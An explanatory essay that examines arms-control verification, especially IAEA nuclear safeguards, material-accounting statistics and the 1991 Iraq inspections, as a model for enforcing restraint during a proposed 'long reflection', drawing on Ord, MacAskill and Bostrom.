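# Arms-control verification as a model for enforcing restraint during a reflection period

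## What a reflection period must prevent, and two ways of watching for it

The reflection period, which its proponents usually call the long reflection, is an idea from moral philosophy. Humanity would put off irreversible steps for decades to many centuries while people debate what is of value. The proposal raises the question of who would check that everybody is really waiting, and one fear is that the checking would mean watching everyone on Earth. Arms-control verification, the work of collecting and judging evidence on whether states keep their agreements about weapons, is a narrower job. Inspectors look at particular materials, sites and events, and the party that answers to them is a state.

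### Why wait, and for how long

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have both promoted the idea of a long reflection. Ord makes it the second of three phases for humanity in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, and he explained the plan in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Humanity would first reach what Ord calls existential security, meaning safety from extinction and permanent ruin. It would then reflect for as long as necessary before building the future it had settled on. Ord puts reflection before building because people may be unable to revise what they do with the universe once they have started.

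MacAskill's concern is moral error. In a 2018 interview, excerpted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he cited Aristotle, a brilliant and morally serious man who thought slavery was justified because it made a good life possible for some. If Aristotle could be that wrong, MacAskill argued, people today probably hold views that their descendants will find just as abominable. He therefore wants civilisation to keep its options open and gather more moral knowledge before it commits itself to anything.

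Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, and perhaps a million from MacAskill in another 2018 interview. MacAskill has also pictured ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He defends such figures by comparing them with the time available. Earth has half a billion to a billion years left, so 10,000 years is at most one part in 50,000 of that, like a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

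The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, opened in 1957, so its record covers less than seventy years. A future system of checks with only a 1 per cent chance of breaking down in any given century would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred centuries without a breakdown.

MacAskill now treats the idea more loosely. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) introduces the term "viatopia" for any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, and presents the long reflection as one proposal for what such a state could look like.

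### The acts to postpone

Settling space is the standard example of a step to put off. MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better*, also for the research organisation Forethought, gives two reasons for delay. First, the solar system holds vast resources that nobody owns, and a country or company with a temporary technological lead could take them and make its lead permanent. The available energy might be a billion times what Earth gets from the sun, enough for the leader to outgrow all its rivals without using force. Second, almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and how people first divide them could shape the future for a very long time.

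The next thing to prevent is fixing one set of values permanently. This is usually called value lock-in, a point after which the values that steer the world stop changing. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes at length, MacAskill worries that a ruling group could use advanced AI to lock in one set of values, since software does not age and can be copied perfectly. Good intentions would not prevent lock-in. In 2018 he imagined a society that tells its obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He called that reckless, although he has some sympathy for the view that there are moral facts to find.

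Proponents of a reflection period have asked for different things on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. In MacAskill's 2018 picture, the reflection follows a great leap in technology, with AI systems supplying arguments and people keeping the final judgement. Superintelligence could then arrive before the reflection starts, and the restraint would apply to what people let it decide. By 2025 he listed slowing the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in AI progress, among the ways to keep options open. Ord went further when he spoke to Wiblin in July 2026. He wants a moratorium on building superintelligence, and he prefers that word to "pause" because a pause ends by default, whereas a moratorium holds until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. He was discussing current AI policy, not the middle phase of his grand plan,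 but the restraint has the same form. He also called verification the key obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China, and thought people dismissed it too quickly.

MacAskill describes a lock-in paradox, in which people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a thorough lock-in of values. The economist Robin Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to enforce a long reflection could itself lock in values. The strength of this objection depends partly on how much power enforcement requires, and checking a few hundred large facilities takes a much smaller apparatus than checking eight billion people.

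### Everyone, or a few states

Another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, worked out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) when each kind of checking would be necessary. His analysis concerns dangerous inventions, but it carries over to moral reflection. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present state, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world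 output lasting over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question and thinks it would be unreasonable to feel sure that it is false.

Bostrom separates the dangers by who would do the damage. In the case he calls "easy nukes", the physics of 1933 turns out differently and anybody can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Controlling the ingredients would fail because they are in every house. Deterrence would fail too, since he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterrable, which is more than eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. The remaining option is for states to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack.

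Bostrom describes a hypothetical surveillance system called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads sound and video, and AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Bostrom estimates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output.

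In the case Bostrom calls "safe first strike," only large states can build the weapons, but the technology gives a decisive advantage to whoever attacks first, so each side has reason to strike out of fear of the other. Tagging citizens would do little, because the danger comes from governments and their incentives. Bostrom's most obvious remedy is an order to dismantle all nuclear weapons, with inspections as intrusive as necessary to guarantee that nobody rebuilds them. He presupposes an effective form of global governance that can give the order and enforce it.

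His scheme has two other types. In "worse global warming", many people each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe. The authorities need not catch every act in advance, because they can hold polluters to account afterwards and a few can go uncaught. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that everyone thought safe destroys the planet. Inspectors could not prevent this, since nobody would have known there was anything to forbid.

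Bostrom describes the freedom tag to show what such cases would require, without recommending it. He says he offers no judgement on the overall balance of arguments, and he names the harms himself: despots could shield themselves from rebellion, people who live under constant recording might become timid and conventional, and a captured world government could end political progress. He does think his analysis gives some reason in favour of stronger surveillance and global governance, and he warns that the time between a dangerous discovery and its misuse might be hours or days, too short to start building a monitoring system. He suggests beginning with partial measures, such as tracking key biological materials better or having a small number of closely monitored firms do all DNA synthesis.

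The hypothetical glass-and-battery bomb uses household items, but nobody can build a real atomic bomb without kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either is hard and costs a great deal. Bostrom treats this as luck, and it also gives inspectors something to look for. He lists the questions that decide whether monitoring can work: how long the preparation takes, how observable it is, and whether an observer can tell it apart from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. He asks them about the surveillance of individuals, but they apply equally to the inspection of states.

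### How verification works

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The steps are much the same for any weapon, so an imaginary treaty limiting long-range bombers can illustrate them.

The states start with a *rule*, which must concern something an outsider can observe, such as "Neither side shall own more than fifty bombers." A rule against planning a surprise attack would not work, because inspectors can't observe plans.

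Each state then makes a *declaration*, its own statement of what it has and where. A declaration is useful even from a state that might cheat, because inspectors can check a few entries instead of searching the entire country. If a state declares forty bombers at two airfields and an inspector counts forty-one, the state must explain the difference, even if it is still under the limit. A government that wants an illegal bomber must therefore keep it away from the declared airfields. That makes it an *undeclared activity*, which is forbidden or reportable work that a party left out of its declaration. Such work is much harder to catch than a wrong number on a list.

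Ord gave Wiblin a real example of a check, involving bombers. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut the number of aircraft that could threaten each other's home soil, and each wanted proof that the other had really given some up. Someone eventually thought of sawing the planes in half on the runway and dragging the halves apart with tractors, so that the other side's spy planes could see the result. When a state uses its own aircraft, satellites and sensors to check another state, they are called national technical means. In this case they were enough, and neither government had to let foreigners board its aircraft. Ord's point was that people found this idea only after thinking about the problem for a long time.

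Somebody then has to judge what the evidence means. Suppose the photographs show nineteen sawn bombers and the treaty called for twenty. The crew may be running late, a cloud may have covered the last bomber, or the state may be cheating. An analyst who treats every discrepancy as a violation will raise false alarms, and governments will learn to ignore them, but one who waits for certainty may get it too late for governments to respond.

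The last step is a *response*. The other party can ask for an explanation, demand another inspection, impose sanctions or leave the treaty. It has to act within the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to get from the first forbidden step to the finished result. If secretly building a weapon takes three years, a yearly inspection leaves time to react. In Bostrom's extreme version of easy nukes, where anyone can make a bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, a yearly inspection would be pointless.

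The freedom tag fits most of this scheme. A rule forbids preparing mass destruction, cameras check for violations, an algorithm and then an officer judge what the cameras record, and the police respond. However, the freedom tag has no declaration. A lone bomber does not submit a list of sites to inspect, so the officers have to look everywhere.

### Where the line runs

Activity monitoring means checking defined materials, sites or events, whoever is involved. Population surveillance means watching people in general to find the few who do something forbidden. Arms control has mostly relied on activity monitoring. Nuclear safeguards account for uranium and plutonium, and seismic stations detect underground test explosions. Under the Open Skies Treaty, unarmed aircraft photograph the territory of other members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a short-notice "challenge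 inspection" of a site it suspects. In each case the inspected party is a state, and the inspectors look for information about materials, events, equipment or sites, so most people never come to their notice.

The two kinds of monitoring differ in who is checked, not in how intrusive the checks are. Activity monitoring can be extremely intrusive for the people who work in an inspected building. Some arrangements fall in between, such as Bostrom's monitored DNA firms, where inspectors deal with only a handful of companies but those companies may have to screen every customer. A treaty that binds only states can also lead to surveillance of their citizens. Bostrom argues that if one person with a home laboratory could start a pandemic that killed billions, other countries would have grounds for complaint against any government that failed to control its citizens closely enough.

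Existing arms control is also less coercive than the inspection regime Bostrom imagines. Governments admit inspectors by agreement, and they can obstruct them or withdraw from the agreement. A reflection period enforced this way would have the same weakness, though it would also leave most people alone.

Each restraint of a reflection period falls on one side of the line or the other depending on how many actors could break it, whether they would need rare materials or large sites, whether the work would leave a signature (a physical trace that others can recognise, such as a seismic wave or an isotope), and how long the breakout would take. A fleet of settlement ships, a data centre training an AI system and a government's decision to make its creed permanent are very different things to look for.

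## Accounting for nuclear material at declared sites

The IAEA's safeguards work much like the imaginary bomber treaty, with uranium and plutonium in place of aircraft. States without nuclear weapons promise in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) never to acquire them, and each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement that puts all of its nuclear material under IAEA checks. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the objective from the model agreement, which is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or unknown purposes, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Inspectors can pursue that objective by auditing stocks, without forming any view of what a government wants. Auditing works well for items that can be counted, but it is much harder for plutonium dissolved in acid.

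### From the first report to the yearly conclusion

A state first reports all its nuclear material, and afterwards reports what it receives, ships, produces and uses up. It also submits the design of each plant. Inspectors compare the design with the actual building, because a pipe missing from the drawings could carry plutonium past every instrument in the plant. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, calls this step design information verification.

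The state and the IAEA divide the sites into material balance areas, each of which is a plant, or part of one, where operators can measure everything that crosses the boundary. At a power reactor, the operators mostly count, since fuel arrives and leaves in whole assemblies with serial numbers. At a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, they have to measure tanks of solution and analyse samples from them. Engineers call plants that handle loose material like this "bulk-handling" plants.

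Operators keep a ledger of the nuclear material in each area. About once a year they stop work, clean out the equipment and measure the whole stock. IAEA inspectors check the operators' figures by counting containers, weighing some, holding radiation detectors to others and sending samples to a laboratory. They also put tamper-evident seals on containers they have measured, so nobody has to measure the contents again if the seals are intact at the next visit. Cameras cover places such as the ponds where spent fuel cools.

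Every year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state. The basic conclusion is that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. What officials call the broader conclusion is that all nuclear material in the state did. To reach it, the IAEA must also have looked for undeclared activity and found no sign of it. This requires the wider access of an additional protocol, a second agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997.

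### How much, and how soon

Any audit needs a tolerance. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, its planning figure for the amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The figure allows for manufacturing losses, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading it as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued for cutting the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

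The time limits come from what the IAEA calls conversion time, a breakout time that estimates how long a state would need, starting from the theft, to turn stolen material into finished metal bomb parts. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the workshops, rehearsed with dummy parts and assembled the bomb's non-nuclear parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
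|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in compounds such as oxide | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in spent fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent.

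The first row of the table looks inconsistent, because a monthly check may come too late if a state can finish the parts in ten days. Cochran tested the estimate against the Hiroshima bomb and calculated that Los Alamos must have made its last uranium parts in nine days or less. He accepts the conversion time but objects to the one-month goal. He also thinks that even a month is too little time for the IAEA to report to the UN Security Council and for diplomats to act, so a tighter goal would not solve the whole problem.

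Moore points out that if the IAEA halved the significant quantity for plutonium, it would have to inspect about twice as often. States that pay for inspections or undergo them therefore have a reason to keep the current figure.

### Which containers to open

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they draw a random sample. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 0.8 kg of plutonium. To steal 8 kg, the operator has to empty ten cans and refill them with something else, and the inspectors need to find only one of those ten to detect the theft.

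If they open *n* cans out of *N*, any particular can escapes with a probability of 1 − *n*/*N*. All *d* of the falsified cans escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting that equal to *b*, the chance of a miss that the inspectors will accept, and solving for *n* gives

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*)).

With *N* = 200, *d* = 10 and *b* = 0.05, the formula gives 51.8, so the inspectors open 52 cans. The formula slightly overstates the number needed, because each clean can they open raises the chance that the next is one of the ten. The exact chance of missing all ten is about 4.5 per cent.

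The number of cans inspectors must open depends on how much each one holds. If each held 2 kg, the thief would need to empty only four, and the inspectors would have to open 106. A thief might also take just 40 grams from each can. A quick check would then find plutonium in every can, and only an instrument that could detect a shortfall of 5 per cent would reveal the theft. Inspectors therefore measure many items crudely and a few precisely. Partial removal is still a concern for spent fuel. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists a better device for detecting it among 17 top priorities for outside support.

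### Material unaccounted for

In a bulk-handling plant, the ledger and the stocktaking almost never agree exactly. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 390 kg. Ten kilograms are unaccounted for, which is more than a significant quantity. Somebody may have taken the plutonium, or it may be stuck inside the pipes, which engineers call holdup, or in waste that is difficult to measure. It may also never have existed, because an instrument read slightly high.

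The size of gap that should worry an inspector depends on the measurement error. If the year's total of 8,000 kg has a standard error of 1 per cent, an accidental gap will typically be roughly 80 kg. Even with nothing stolen, the accounts would show a shortfall of at least 80 kg about one year in six.

If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years when no material is missing, the alarm threshold is 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. A loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger. The smallest loss the inspectors can detect with that probability is about 3.3 times the 80 kg standard error, or 264 kg (33 significant quantities).

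If one significant quantity were stolen, the alarm would go off about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if nothing were stolen. A yearly balance at such a plant therefore gives inspectors almost no evidence of whether one bomb's worth is missing.

### Miller's argument and the record since

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this case in 1990. He calculated a threshold of 246 kg for a plant processing 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the size Japan planned at Rokkasho. His figure is a little below 264 kg because it implies slightly less plutonium in the fuel. He concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own goals at large plutonium plants, for technical and political reasons.

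The outside experts who proposed the goals to the IAEA in 1977 described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, as Cochran notes. But Miller thought it reasonable to treat them as tests of whether safeguards work, partly because a national accounting system strict enough to expose a state would also deter theft by staff. For a while the IAEA used a looser target, based on what instruments could detect, and then apparently dropped it. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that some people saw dropping it as a tightening of standards, but he suspects it also hid an embarrassing number.

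Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, checked whether the improvements that Miller's paper said could have made the goals achievable had happened. Miller had hoped for more accurate measurement, but the IAEA's expected error for a reprocessing plant was 1 per cent in 2001, the same as in 1990. Miller had also hoped for better instruments for waste and scrap, but at Tokai in Japan the error on heavily contaminated scrap ranged from 10 to 50 per cent, against an international standard of 4 per cent.

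His most promising proposal was to balance the plutonium accounts every week. The example plant processes about 154 kg a week, so a 1 per cent error is about 1.5 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of 5 kg. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so operators would have to measure the plutonium while it was still moving through the pipes and tanks. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) cites a report of a 6 per cent error for one such system at Rokkasho. If the pipes held 100 kg, that alone would be an error of 6 kg on a single reading.

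More frequent tests also mean more false alarms. At a 5 per cent rate, 52 weekly tests would produce two or three a year at a plant that diverts no material. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many alarms may start ignoring them or switch the system off.

A leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, was an unplanned test of the weekly approach. In 2001 the operator and the European inspectors responsible for the plant had described near-real-time accounting there as fully operational. A pipe then leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed, releasing solution that contained about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. The company's safeguards staff spotted the gap in the accounts in March 2005, before any safety instrument revealed the leak, and Lyman credits the accounting system for that. But the goal was to detect a loss of 8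 kg within a month, and nobody at Thorp was trying to hide the loss.

At a fuel factory in Tokai, plutonium powder gradually built up in the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle it, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg. Engineers had built a system to measure the powder in place, but its error was about 15 per cent, or roughly 10 kg. The IAEA therefore could not rule out the theft of a bomb's worth, even if nearly all the missing plutonium was in the cabinets. It asked the operator to cut them open. The operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, the Washington advocacy group that had issued Miller's paper, made the dispute public. The clean-up cost $100 million, and by November 1996 the amount unaccounted for was below 10 kg.

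Kuperman and colleagues present no evidence that anyone stole plutonium in either case. They also oppose building more such plants and examine cases that went wrong. Even so, the basic arithmetic does not depend on them. Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, acknowledged in 2006 that the system would fall far short of detecting one significant quantity even with an error of 0.7 or 0.8 per cent. At 0.7 per cent, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would still be about 184 kg. Johnson (2009), in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*, put the uncertainty at 80 kg for an error of 1 per cent and said this was why the IAEA required additional measures.

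### Watching the exits

When inspectors cannot show that all the plutonium is still there, the additional measures let them try to show that nobody had a chance to remove it. Some reprocessing plants now have seals on the tanks that hold plutonium solution, and cameras that watch spent fuel on its way to the machine that chops it up. Johnson recommended inspections at random times and short notice. Anyone removing plutonium would then have to hide the loss in the accounts, get past the seals and cameras, and avoid being caught by an inspection.

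This is a sensible but incomplete answer to Miller. Kuperman and colleagues object that a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras and seals to cover, and that many of Johnson's measures were not yet in place at Rokkasho when they wrote. The IAEA also shares an analytical laboratory with the operator there, a compromise over cost and convenience that could allow tampering. The team that designed the Rokkasho system named "open and full cooperation" as the most important factor in its success. A government planning a theft would not cooperate in that way, but a state that suddenly stopped cooperating would alert inspectors.

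An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel should not produce bomb-grade uranium, and if it does, tiny particles almost always escape and settle on nearby surfaces. Inspectors have wiped those surfaces and analysed the dust since the mid-1990s. Miller, whose later work Cochran quotes, thought this had dramatically improved the chance of catching illicit production at a declared plant. But inspectors still had no good way of telling whether a plant was making more low-enriched uranium than its operator declared, and a state could enrich the surplus further in a small secret plant.

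Kuperman and colleagues counted only about 25 enrichment, reprocessing and plutonium-fuel plants in operation worldwide, and the IAEA does most of its work at places where the accounting problem is much less severe. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), analysts estimate how long each route to a bomb would take a state, and inspectors look harder at routes of two years or less and at those that use the most dangerous materials. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states. In almost all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

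The IAEA can relax checks at declared plants in a state where it has found no undeclared activity. It reasons that a thief would need a secret plant to process the material, and that inspectors would find the plant. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that inspectors would find every secret plant, and point out that the thief could send the material to another country.

### Size and cost

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals.

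The IAEA does this with a small staff and budget. It reports that in 2023 it had 848 safeguards staff, a regular safeguards budget of €162 million and €28 million in voluntary contributions. It had 235,939 significant quantities of material under safeguards that year, so it spent about €800 on each. That is two to three euro cents per person per year for a world population of eight billion, compared with about $140 per person per year for Bostrom's freedom tags. The tags would do a much larger job, but the gap gives some idea of how much a reflection period could save wherever checking materials was enough.

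The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but the agency depends increasingly on voluntary contributions for new equipment and methods. It says its workload is growing and its budgets are strained.

The broader conclusion, that no nuclear material is undeclared, covers far fewer states than the inspections do. The IAEA reached it for 75 of the 190 states in 2024, or 39 per cent. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the same number for 2025, with evaluations still under way in 63 other states. An unfinished evaluation does not mean the IAEA suspects anything. The IAEA did not reach the broader conclusion for Ukraine because the war keeps inspectors from some of its declared material, but they found nothing in Ukraine to cause concern. The IAEA drew no conclusion for another 15 states in 2024. These states have little or no nuclear material and still use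 an old form of agreement that excuses them from an initial report and from inspections.

### What the accounts leave out

The accounts exclude warheads, and the states with the most nuclear weapons have the fewest accounting obligations. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT offer selected civilian facilities for inspection and may withdraw material from them. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept checks only on particular items.

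Inspectors also do not follow individuals. Lyman points out that the IAEA has no formal authority over a worker who smuggles plutonium out for a criminal gang, because that is the national government's responsibility. Governments deal with such theft through guards, badges, exit searches and rules on who may enter. Some personal surveillance therefore accompanies nuclear safeguards, but national governments carry it out, mainly on people who work at or visit the plants.

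A bomb programme can also make a lot of progress without using nuclear material. Scientists can do the calculations, test the conventional explosives and rehearse with substitute metal, and none of this would change the accounts. The IAEA assumes this work is already done when it estimates conversion times.

An audit of declared sites also does not cover undeclared ones. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), described how this gap became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, with the discovery that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, some of it close to the research sites that IAEA inspectors were visiting.

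## Finding undeclared sites: Iraq before and after 1991

In the 1980s Iraq was trying to build an atomic bomb, and it did much of the development work at Tuwaitha, a research centre a few kilometres south of Baghdad. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year to check the fuel for its reactors. As far as they could tell, Iraq's nuclear material was in order, but they never entered the buildings used for the bomb work. The IAEA discovered this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. In 2003 the United States and its allies made the opposite mistake and invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had.

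### What the inspectors were there to see

According to Thorne (1992), *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, the IAEA's inspections at Tuwaitha before the war covered two research reactors, a small laboratory for making fuel, and a store. Together they took up little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but the IAEA had no hard information.

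The secret programme, code-named Petrochemical-3, cost more than three billion dollars, according to *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* by Garry Dillon and Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's investigation one after the other. Its scientists tried every known way of making bomb material but put most of their effort into machines called calutrons. A calutron turns a uranium compound into a beam of electrically charged atoms and bends the beam with a huge magnet. Uranium-235 atoms are slightly lighter than the rest, so they follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector. American engineers had used calutrons in the Second World War and then abandoned them for a cheaper process, which may be why few people expected to find any in Iraq.

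Iraq was building two calutron plants. The building at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was nearly complete and held some of its machines, while Sharqat was still a construction site. Dillon and Baute estimate that the two plants together would have made about 20 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb. A separate centrifuge project was much further behind. Iraq had run a single modern centrifuge, and at its measured output, a hundred of them would have needed a year to make one kilogram of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium.

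Iraq had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It had bought some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and extracted more from phosphate ore at a fertiliser plant. By the IAEA's planning figures, 400 tonnes is about 37 significant quantities. No audit could have found a shortfall, because the uranium had never been in the accounts.

Scientists at Tuwaitha also extracted plutonium, only about five grams, from material they had irradiated in a reactor that inspectors visited every six months.

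Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) argue in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* that safeguards failed in Iraq because the IAEA had no procedure for finding a programme with no obvious link to a declared site. It could in principle have demanded a special inspection elsewhere, but it did not know where to ask to go. In the paper's terms, inspectors in the 1980s checked the correctness of a declaration, meaning that the listed items were really there, but not its completeness, meaning that nothing was missing from the list.

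Dillon and Baute accept that Iraq was a serious failure of safeguards, but they blame the design of the system, not the staff who ran it. They have an obvious interest in that view, but the Office of Technology Assessment, which had none, also traced the problem to the IAEA's task. Member states had implicitly asked the agency to watch known facilities. Dillon and Baute do think somebody should have noticed. Looking back at press reports from the late 1980s, they found enough to arouse suspicion, and they presume that intelligence agencies had more.

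The fuel checks addressed a real risk. In 1995 Iraq admitted that after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 it had started a "crash programme" to extract the highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel and make one bomb quickly. Inspectors found the fuel intact in May 1991. With visits only every six months, though, Iraq might have had several months' head start before anyone noticed the fuel was missing.

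### Any place, at any time

The UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in resolution 687 of April 1991. Iraq had to declare all its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and accept their destruction. Economic sanctions would stay in place until it complied. The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and created a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), for the other weapons. The IAEA set up an Action Team of three professionals and two clerks, and borrowed specialists from its own inspectorate and from governments.

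The inspectors had far greater powers than the IAEA has under any ordinary agreement. They could go anywhere, see any document and question anyone. Dillon and Baute call these rights "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede". The Council allowed 45 days for planning the destruction and another 45 for carrying it out, but the IAEA did not finish most of it until early 1994.

Iraq first declared that it had nothing. When the IAEA objected, it sent a second list that covered its known peaceful sites but left out every plant it had built for the bomb. The first inspection team reached Tuwaitha in May 1991 and found it in ruins from the bombing. Someone had since wrecked certain buildings further, burned records and brought in rubble from elsewhere to hide what had gone on there. At Tarmiya, the team noticed that a plant Iraq said made transformers had an enormous electricity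 supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which made no sense for a transformer factory.

Governments then began to share intelligence. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the team had left, and veterans of the wartime American calutron programme studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya. The discs were calutron magnets. A second team tracked them to a military camp, where guards kept the inspectors out for three days. By the time they got in, the equipment had gone. Three days later they arrived unannounced at another camp and were again refused entry. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment, some of it uncovered. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear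 Weapons*, a digest of IAEA reports compiled by the Federation of American Scientists.

Iraq declared its enrichment work within days, on 7 July, but insisted that it was peaceful. In September, acting on another tip, inspectors searched two buildings in central Baghdad and found trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials took the papers by force and returned only part of the collection some hours later. But several inspectors had hidden pages on themselves, including a progress report showing that a plant called Al Atheer was meant to develop and produce nuclear weapons. The next day the inspectors refused to give up a second set of documents, and Iraqi officials trapped them in a car park for three days and nights while television cameras broadcast the confrontation. Even then, Iraq admitted only to research that might be useful if its leaders ever decided to build a bomb.

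The inspectors and the Iraqis they supervised eventually destroyed more than 50,000 square metres of buildings, over 1,900 pieces of equipment and some 600 tons of special alloys. By February 1994 the IAEA had removed all the bomb-usable uranium it knew of. In a 1997 paper that the IAEA circulated, Iraq put the total inspection effort, excluding long-term monitoring, at 5,057 person-days. That is about fourteen years of one person's time, very little for dismantling a three-billion-dollar programme.

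From August 1994 the IAEA kept inspectors in Baghdad permanently, and they could visit any site without warning. They sampled river water for traces of forbidden work, tested air, soil and plants, and interviewed nuclear specialists at their workplaces. Dillon and Baute's idea was that the whole country was subject to monitoring, and the Action Team would choose which parts to check routinely. This monitoring was broader than accounting for fuel, but the inspectors were still looking for traces of particular industrial processes and had no reason to investigate people whose work was unrelated to them.

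UNSCOM had a harder time. Iraq denied for four years that it had a biological weapons programme, the Arms Control Association notes, and UNSCOM considered Iraq's eventual declarations too poor even to give a starting point. Iraq also failed to account for thousands of chemical warheads, which it said it had used, lost or destroyed. A uranium plant needs large buildings and a lot of electricity, whereas equipment with ordinary uses can also grow germs.

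### Tips, defectors and the charge of spying

Without outside intelligence, the IAEA would probably have taken much longer to find the calutrons and might have missed the weapons documents. The other major gain came from the defection of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised all of Iraq's weapons programmes. When he fled to Jordan in August 1995, the Iraqi government hurried to give its own version first and invited the inspectors back to hear new admissions.

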